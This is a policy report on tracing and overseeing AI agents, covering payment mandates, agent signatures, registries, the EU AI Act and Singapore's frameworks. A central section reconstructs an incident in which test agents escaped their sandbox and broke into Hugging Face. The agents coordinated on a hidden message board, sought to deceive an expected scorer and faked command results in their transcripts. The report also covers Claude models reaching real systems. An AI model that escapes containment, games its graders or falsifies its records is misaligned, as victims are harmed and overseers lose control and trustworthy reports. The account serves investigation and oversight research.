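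### How strong the evidence is

A signature makes a shopper's approval easier to prove, but it doesn't help the shopper understand what they are approving. A shopper may approve two product numbers without checking them, much as participants in Yan's experiment approved unwanted actions. The shop then has strong evidence that the shopper agreed. The trusted surface should therefore show both the details the software needs to check and the information the shopper needs, such as which jugs each filter fits.

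AP2 also allows a trusted agent provider to sign with its own key instead of the shopper's, after obtaining the shopper's consent. The sample open mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* names a key called "agent-provider-key-1". A mandate signed this way proves that the provider vouched for the shopper's consent. If the shopper denies approving the purchase, resolving the dispute depends on the provider's honesty and records, and the provider may have a financial interest in the outcome.

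AP2 also splits the evidence between companies. The credential provider and the processor can supply the payment documents, but only the agent and the shop can supply the checkout mandate, which shows what the shopper bought. This protects privacy because the card company does not need to see the basket. The specification sets no retention period and provides no automatic way to request the missing documents. A shop can lose a signed mandate or be slow to produce it, though it cannot alter one unnoticed.

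The expiry date involves a similar compromise. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and its sample open mandate is valid for one hour. A shopper waiting for a lower price may need a mandate that lasts several weeks. Anyone who stole the agent's key and the mandates during that time could try to use them, though only within the mandates' limits.

AP2 shows that a key had permission to buy, but not which company's agent held the key. According to the payments company Eco, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol signs the agent's identity into web requests, much as Web Bot Auth does. A shop that wants to know both who sent an agent and what it may buy will therefore need two systems.

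AP2's development has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. Lumar's *AP2* still described adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026, with no independent measurements.

### What agent developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index gave websites no stable identifier to verify. The products' developers also disclosed little about safety. They published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations covering the agent itself, as distinct from the model it used: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

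A signature would only identify who acted. The bookkeeping seller could reliably name the service that had cancelled the subscription, but might find nothing about whether anyone had tested how its agent handles irreversible actions. The index covers only the period up to the end of 2025, so it probably understates how many agents identify themselves now. Developers listed in it without published tests may also have run tests they didn't publish.

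### Gatekeepers, privacy and agents that do not sign

Critics may worry that signatures will give large infrastructure companies control over which agents can use the web. Cloudflare, for example, helps write the standard and screens visitors for many websites. If it trusted only signed agents from companies it knew, a small developer's agents could lose access to much of the web.

The objection is justified, but the danger comes from the lists that websites and payment companies use to decide which signatures to trust, not from the protocol itself. Under the protocol, anyone with a web domain can publish a key without asking permission, and a website can check signatures itself. Under the earlier version of AP2, trust was to depend at first on "manually curated allow lists of approved agents", and the current version still provides for lists of trusted agent providers. Each company can keep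 its own list, but a small shop will probably adopt one from its payment processor. The remedy is to require the keepers of influential lists to publish their criteria and give rejected developers a way to appeal.

Privacy depends on how many people share a key. If an agent service uses the same key for a million customers, its signature reveals little about any one of them. If the architecture firm ran its own agent and signed with its own domain, the signature would reveal the firm's name to every website the agent visited, including the site of a competitor whose prices it was comparing. A personal key would be worse, because websites could use it to track its owner from one site to another.

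The August version of the draft forbade keys tied to one person. In September Meunier and Major replaced the ban with a warning that such keys expose personal information and make tracking possible. The ban seems better for ordinary browsing, where a website rarely needs to know who is reading, and a shop could still identify customers who log in. However, a key gives the most privacy when many people share it, which favours the large services that critics of gatekeeping already worry about.

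Operators with something to hide will not sign, or will abandon a domain with a bad reputation and register another. Meunier and Major accept this and aim the protocol at honest operators who want websites to recognise their agents. They also warn that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most requests, including those from people, are unsigned. A website that refused every unsigned request would shut out its human visitors.

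Signatures are still useful in these conditions. A website can give recognised agents more access without trusting everyone else, and it can complain to a service whose agents misbehave. A shop can refuse to deal with an agent that has no mandate. But an agent that uses a saved card in the shopper's logged-in browser can go through the ordinary checkout, where the shop may mistake it for a person. Finding agents that carry no identifier requires other methods, such as planting recognisable signals in what they read.

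### Public registration of agents

A public register could supply some of the information that a signature lacks. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related draft, describes a "card" on which a service states its agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected number of requests. A register could list the addresses of these cards, so that a website owner who received a signed request could look up the agent's purpose. The cards could also give an address for complaints.

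The entries would be only as reliable as the checks behind them. An operator can describe a scam agent as a research assistant, and someone would have to discover the lie. A database can hold tens of millions of agents, as Microsoft's Agent 365 already does, but no public authority could examine each one, and many agents exist only for a single task.

Compulsory registration would also affect people who run a harmless agent at home, and a public list of their names would expose them to harassment. Someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, meanwhile, could ignore the requirement or give a false name. Enforcing it would require a way to find unregistered agents, which is the problem registration was supposed to solve.

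Registering services seems more practical than registering every agent. A company that runs agents for many customers could be required to publish its keys, a working contact for complaints and a summary of its safety tests. It would keep a record of its customers' names and disclose them only through a legal process. Chan and colleagues considered IDs most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts people. The same test could determine which services have to register, and would exempt a hobbyist whose agent only reads public web pages.

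## The Hugging Face intrusion and the reconstruction of many agents' actions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut them off without finding out whose they were, and OpenAI took another week to realise they were its own.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. They got out of the test environment, entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and copied private data and source code. OpenAI had not asked them to do any of this. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

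### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much a victim can learn from its own logs. The company used more than 17,000 recorded events to work out the sequence of the attack and which login details the intruder had taken. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who ran them.

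Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack commands with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open model on its own computers.

OpenAI had received several warnings before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report of August.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
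| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal system, and take it offline | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt system | |
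| 11–13 July | Unaware of the attack | Detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16 July | | Discloses the attack, source unknown |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to ExploitGym, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacts the company | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |

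The two companies then found more matches. The name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used both appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

Neither company could have made this connection alone. It depended on OpenAI noticing the later activity and getting in touch. On 17 July the two companies had already been in contact about the attack, but OpenAI was asking because it might have been a victim itself. A tracing method like the one Chocron and colleagues propose would let the victim start the search.

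The response to the alert of 27 June was also a failure of human oversight. Staff had traced the activity to a particular test, knew about the message board and could have stopped the run. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication "was not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response, even after the outage in July.

### The records METR received

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

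The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate what was missing, the investigators drew a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the writers of only three of the 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on around 300 such messages and found the writers of 25% of them.

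OpenAI then provided a much larger set, selected with a simple search for use of the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more. They concluded that the agents in this set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Any organisation with two separate records of the same events could use this test. METR could measure what the transcripts lacked because the board independently recorded some of the same actions. In the earlier payment-reminder example, the auditor saw eight of the agent's ten actions and could not know that two were missing.

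The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from the points where an agent had seen a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but estimates could be off by hours where clock readings were sparse. This uncertainty makes it harder to determine which agents influenced others. At least three agents appear to have falsified a command's result before another agent announced a method for doing so, but METR notes that inaccurate times could explain the apparent order.

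Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, often millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

### What the agents did and why

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

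The agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they did not simply submit the answers. OpenAI was not using such a check, but hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

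To study motives, METR had its analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason those agents had written down. They found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, while 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 a wish to help the others. When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%.

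OpenAI's report has a different emphasis and describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely and considers the two motives hard to separate, since an agent could study another's attempt to learn how the scorer had judged that attempt. The motive matters for prevention because removing solutions from Hugging Face would not discourage an agent looking for the scorer.

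All of this relies on the agents' written reasoning, which can omit what influenced them. That reasoning is still better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the agents wrote it while they were acting, before anyone asked them to explain. The agreement between 97 transcripts is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because most of these agents ran on the same model and all had access to the same board.

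The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The agent that first found working Hugging Face login details later vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, which it regarded as manipulating a real person. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and found none that tried.

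### How reliable the reconstruction is

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent faked the result of a command. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out more skilful fakes.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This statement and METR's finding seem to conflict, but both could be true if the log accurately recorded a false result that the system returned. In that case, a tamper-evident log would also have preserved the false result.

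The message board may also be unreliable, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system it ran on. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages and thinks significant changes are unlikely, but the transcripts it received do not cover that last day.

The analysis agents made errors. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but is not confident that it would have detected them.

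METR is fairly confident about how many agents took part and the order of the main events, but less confident about motives and individual episodes. It could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away, to test how the agents would have behaved in other circumstances. It also never learned why a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July.

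OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that only OpenAI's own report covers the whole course of events. The agreed terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and how well the company had investigated.

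OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the text indicates otherwise. It also admits that it knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that nobody should call *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. This objection is strongest for the questions that OpenAI kept out of scope. It is weaker for the findings about the message board, since METR reported that its early transcripts held only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and OpenAI then supplied a nearly complete set. Another commenter objected that analysis by a participating model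 would fail badly if the models were colluding. METR concedes much the same, and repeating the analysis with another company's model would have been a sensible check.

### When agents build on one another's work

Many agents carried out the attack together. One started the message board and asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face. A second found and posted some, and the next day it discovered the first way to obtain internal data. A third repeated the method and shared its version. By the time a fourth gained deeper access and began assigning work to others, hundreds of agents were taking part.

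Each agent's contribution is hard to determine. The first had only asked a question, and if the fourth had stopped, another agent might have taken its place. Contributions also outlasted the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system.

All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so deciding which company should answer for the attack doesn't require dividing responsibility among them. That would change if the agents had different operators. Suppose the architecture firm's agent puts a supplier's password in a folder that the firm shares with a builder. The builder's agent uses the password to look up an order and notes in the folder that the order seems to be a duplicate. An agent working for the property's owner reads the note and cancels the order, which was not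 a duplicate. Each operator's log would show one fairly small step, and no single log would be enough to explain the cancellation.

An investigator needs records of the handovers between agents to explain what happened. METR had some of these records, or could reconstruct them, because one company held everything.

| Record of the handover | What it helps to establish | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
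| Verified sender | Which agent passed something on | Names the agents chose themselves, checked against transcripts |
| Exact content | Whether it was a fact, a tool, a password or an instruction | The messages, and 4,489 readable files out of at least 5,855 |
| Who read it, and when | Whether a later agent used it or found the same thing alone | Transcripts with estimated times |
| Permissions on both sides | Whether the sender could share it and the recipient could use it | The original tasks, which did not authorise the attack |
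| Resulting action | What the handover contributed to the harm | Transcripts, with some gaps |

The third row is easy to overlook. An ordinary message log shows what an agent sent but not what it read, so the builder could deny that its agent ever opened the folder. Without a record of reads, an investigator also cannot tell whether an agent copied an idea or came up with it independently. METR found, for example, that two agents had probably each invented a personal mailbox on the board without knowing of the other's.

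An agent's memory is no substitute for such records. Some agents' environments reset during the test, returning the agents to an earlier state, but their messages stayed on the board. One agent then found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

The agents themselves ran into the problem in the first row. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages with digital keys, and by the end of the day 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. But nothing tied a key to a particular run or operator, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

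Handover records would also need to include assignments. The most active early coordinator sent hundreds of them, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. An agent that asks others to act contributes differently from one that only shares a discovery, even if neither touches the victim's systems. An operator could reasonably be expected to control requests more strictly than shared discoveries, by letting its agents take instructions only from senders it has approved.

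### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

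The Claude models started with a false belief from their instructions, whereas OpenAI's agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. But the Claude models also saw evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found that they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

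A model in this position can notice that a website looks real, but it cannot inspect the test's settings. The designers could inspect them, and they could have tried to reach an outside address from the test environment before telling the model that everything around it was simulated. Telling it this also made its caution less useful as a safeguard, because a model that believes the statement will treat a real company as part of the exercise.

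Anthropic could know more than the designers of any one test because it could compare incidents, while the owners of the outside systems had no warning. Once it had found one environment with an unintended connection, it had reason to check the others before running them again. How much blame it deserves for the later incidents therefore depends on when it learned of the first, which is a different date from when it disclosed them.

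Anthropic made this assessment of its own models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Comparable records would make it easier to tell whether model misbehavior at two companies had the same cause or only a similar outcome.

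### California's suit against OpenAI

By September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. A year earlier, Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring under an agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

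A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition believes the company failed to test its technology responsibly. The statement describes the model as one OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI says the main model was for internal research only. The distinction could affect which laws apply, since a company can cause harm with a model it has never offered to customers.

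California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that the company could reasonably have expected it, will depend heavily on how broadly a court describes it. Few people would have predicted an attack on Hugging Face by 700 cooperating agents, but it was much easier to predict that agents would leave a test environment they had left before.

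According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had seen unauthorised internet access in May, traced an alert to ExploitGym in June and found an internal system compromised on 5 July. Tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. California could argue from this that a workable safeguard was available, although a system built after an incident is weak evidence of what a company could have had in place beforehand.

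In OpenAI's defence, it rebuilt the compromised system and added restrictions before resuming the tests, and the agents then exploited a previously unknown weakness. The report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and messages from other agents. This explanation is more convincing for the scale of the attack than for the first escape. The impossible tasks were also a known risk, since ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be unsolvable.

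OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". California's case depends largely on whether the events of May to early July were already sufficient warning. The suit was less than three weeks old at the start of December, so its allegations remain untested.

The most important evidence is probably OpenAI's internal communications, which METR's investigation did not cover. A court can order a company to produce such records. They could show who received the alert of 27 June, what that person knew about the agents' earlier behaviour, and why the test continued.

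## Logging and oversight duties in the EU AI Act and Singapore's agent framework

California can ask a court to make OpenAI hand over its records of the Hugging Face attack, but only the records that someone kept. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build automatic logs into certain AI systems so that such records exist, and to build in human oversight. These requirements cover only some agents and do not apply until December 2027. Singapore recommends similar measures for agents in a voluntary framework.

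### Duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check. The others are intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and border control.

The Act divides the duties between two parties. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it professionally. These articles matter most for tracing and supervising agents:

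- **Logs (Article 12):** a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation.
- **Human oversight (Article 14):** the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- **Retention (Articles 19 and 26):** providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless another law sets a different period.
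- **Disclosure (Article 50):** people who deal directly with an AI system must be able to tell that it is one. This duty also applies to systems that are not high-risk.

Article 12 does not define what counts as an event. It lists required log details only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when someone used the system and who checked the result. An agent's provider must therefore decide whether to record conversations, tool calls or individual file reads. The gap in Copilot's log shows why this choice matters. Article 12 also does not mention protecting logs against tampering.

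The retention duty depends on who controls the logs. If an agent runs in the provider's cloud, the provider may hold most of the logs, and the deployer has to keep only those it controls. A deployer that wants to investigate for itself should therefore negotiate a contract that gives it access to the full logs.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, these people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These requirements go beyond providing an approval button, which people often press for actions they did not want. But the Act sets no minimum for how many mistakes an overseer must catch.

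### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties under Article 50; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
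| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including logs, retention and human oversight |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, so a company designing an agent's log had no finished harmonised standard for logging to follow.

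The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For agents, the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. A vendor may replace only the language model inside an agent, which can change the agent's behaviour considerably even though the product looks the same.

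### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells employers an agent that reads job applications, compares them with the job description and gives the recruiter a list of the best five. The recruiter can change the list and makes the final decision.

This agent is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, give almost the same example. Recruiters there can override the tool, but its scores are a primary input for their decision, and it could give low rankings to women or people with disabilities. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk duties just by requiring a person to approve the result.

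Some recruitment tools are exempt because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task. The exemption may cover software that converts applications into another file format, or a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already defined. It does not cover a tool that determines which qualifications the job requires, or any system that profiles people.

A provider might try to split the agent into parts, with one extracting skills from applications, another comparing them with the job and a third producing the list. Under the draft, authorities would assess these parts together, and the European Commission explicitly applies this rule to agents that work through linked actions. The rule is sensible because developers can divide almost any agent's work into steps that look harmless individually.

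From December 2027, the provider of such an agent will have to supply the logs and the means of oversight, unless the agent qualifies for the exemption for older systems. The employer will have to keep the logs it controls, tell applicants that it uses the agent and appoint a trained person to oversee it. Article 86 entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision.

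To give that explanation, the employer would need to know which version of the job description the agent used, which applications it opened, how it scored them and whether the recruiter changed the order. The employer would equally need to know which applications the agent never opened. If the agent ran a keyword search first and read only the results, a log of scores would omit everyone the search had excluded.

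### A browser agent that books travel

Booking a flight is not an Annex III use, so the duties on logs, retention and human oversight do not apply to a browser agent that a vendor offers for booking travel. Such an agent could book the wrong week and leave no record without breaking those rules. Someone who uses it to book a private holiday has no duties as a deployer.

A company that uses the agent for business trips has one general duty relevant to supervision, which is to take measures to support AI literacy among the people who operate AI systems for it. This duty applies to both providers and deployers. Before the July amendments softened it, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

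The disclosure duty in Article 50 may also apply. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, it applies only if the system is intended to interact with people and does so through direct communication. An agent that fills in a hotel's booking form is probably communicating only with the hotel's software, but if it emails the reception desk to ask for a late check-in, it is communicating with a person.

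The vendor may not know in advance which of these the agent will do. According to Conventus Law, the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 addressed this by requiring an agent to disclose that it is artificial wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that the draft also extended disclosure to third parties the agent contacts, which would include the hotel's receptionist.

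The Commission adopted the final version, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), on 20 July. It too specifically addresses agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

Disclosure under Article 50 does little to make an agent's actions traceable. A receptionist contacted by an agent learns that the message came from an AI system, but not whose system it is or who authorised the request. Article 50 also does not require an agent to identify itself to a website when no person is involved, so it would not have settled Amazon's complaint that Comet's traffic looked like Chrome's.

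### When a general agent counts as high-risk

Many vendors advertise a single browser agent for almost any task on the web, which could make it high-risk under the European Commission's draft. If a vendor presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them.

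DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may set a high bar for vendors. Hogan Lovells calls it "a very significant expansion" that could reach agents. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. If the Court agreed with the Commission, a general agent would need a log even when booking a flight, because the classification applies to the whole system.

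The Commission is right that a vendor should not be able to advertise an agent for recruitment and disclaim that use in the small print. But vendors will probably respond with clearer exclusions, which won't stop customers from using the agent for recruitment.

Suppose the architecture firm is hiring a draughtsperson, and the office manager asks its browser agent to read 80 applications and pick the best five. If the vendor has not properly excluded recruitment, the agent may already be high-risk, in which case the vendor has the provider's duties and the firm has the deployer's. If the vendor has excluded recruitment, the firm may have changed the agent's purpose, which can make the firm the provider under Article 25. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose as one way this can happen.

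A firm that becomes the provider has to assess risks, prepare technical documentation and make sure the agent keeps adequate logs. The architecture firm could hardly do this for a product it cannot modify. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help by providing information and technical access, and the July amendments added fines for failing to do so. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that this obligation does not apply if the original provider expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The firm would therefore be most likely to become the provider when it had no right to the original provider's help.

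It is unclear whether a single instruction is enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will matter a lot to small companies. Until they are published, the architecture firm would be safest keeping its browser agent away from job applications.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers agents used for any purpose. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), dates the launch to 22 January and describes the framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies.

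Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises its four parts:

1. Assess the risks and limit the agent's powers before using it.
2. Make people accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life.
4. Help users act responsibly by giving them information and training.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which compares rules and industry practice for agents in several countries, describes Singapore's framework in more detail. To help limit risk, the framework asks organisations to give agents identities, so that they can follow what each one does and establish who is accountable for it. It also asks them to define points at which an agent needs human approval. High-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the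 user can each trigger this requirement.

These triggers would cover cases that the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. When the architecture firm's agent cancelled the bookkeeping program, it agreed to let the seller delete all stored files after 30 days. An organisation following the framework should have treated that as an irreversible action and required approval.

In a case study, IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw, the open-source program behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. It recommended running critical safeguards, such as a kill switch, separately from the agent so that the agent cannot tamper with them. Microsoft's containers use the same principle.

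Under Singapore's framework, the main responsibility falls on the organisation that deploys the agent, whether it built the agent or bought it from a developer. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Following the framework would not necessarily protect a company from that responsibility.

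### Auditability in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published in July, is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It creates no legal duties. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents and divides the work among developers, deployers and the companies that run the platforms.

One of these principles is auditability, which here applies during a run as well as afterwards. Bengio and colleagues divide the task as follows:

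- The agent's developer builds a log of inputs, tool calls with their details, outputs and outcomes, and gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- The deployer adapts the log to its own use of the agent, protects it from tampering and sets up alerts.
- Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps their records consistent.

The last duty would not have helped with the cancelled order at the architecture firm's supplier, because those agents only shared a folder and no one ran software to coordinate them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governing multiple agents remains a pressing challenge.

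They also want logs to include reasoning, such as plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This could reveal that an agent had considered and dismissed a safer option. But Bengio and colleagues note, in discussing a different principle, that written reasoning does not always reflect how the agent made its decision, so the record of actions has to be sufficient without the reasoning.

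Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs, but a provider could argue that an editable log with few details satisfies its wording. Bengio and colleagues therefore overstate the Act's requirements when they conclude that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

The table compares the Act's high-risk duties with the two Singapore documents.

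| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Events relevant to risks, monitoring and operation | Each agent's behaviour and who is accountable for it | Inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning |
| Who can intervene | Trained people appointed by the deployer | People at defined points, such as before an irreversible action | Human operators, who can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent |
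| What follows a breach | Orders to correct the problem and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No penalty under the framework, but other laws still apply | No penalty |

For smaller companies, the cap on EU fines is the lower of the two amounts. None of the three documents sets out how to compensate people harmed by an agent, which is a matter for liability law.

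### Rules based on purpose and agents without a fixed purpose

The main objection to applying the AI Act to agents is that its high-risk rules were written for systems with a fixed purpose. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the one stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A general agent gets a new task with every instruction, and the provider may never learn what the task was. Bengio and colleagues write that regulation has "yet to catch up" as agents gain more autonomy.

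*EU AI Act FAQ*, a third-party summary of questions and answers about the Act, quotes the view that the Act's definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". This view is convincing, at least about the definitions. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions that can affect virtual environments. An agent that deletes a database easily fits that definition.

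But the objection is more about the duties than the definitions. The agents at SaaStr and PocketOS both deleted live business data, yet neither task would have triggered the duty to keep logs, because Annex III does not list software work as such. By contrast, an agent that ranks five applicants for a summer job has to meet all the high-risk requirements.

Another approach bases duties on what an agent can do. Singapore's Government Technology Agency does this in its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a way to adapt to new developments. Such a rule could require a reliable log from any agent that can make payments or permanently delete other people's data. It would cover the deletions, but also many harmless agents, since almost every coding agent can delete something. Rules based on an agent's purpose spare most of these agents and protect job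 applicants from a kind of harm that a list of technical powers would miss.

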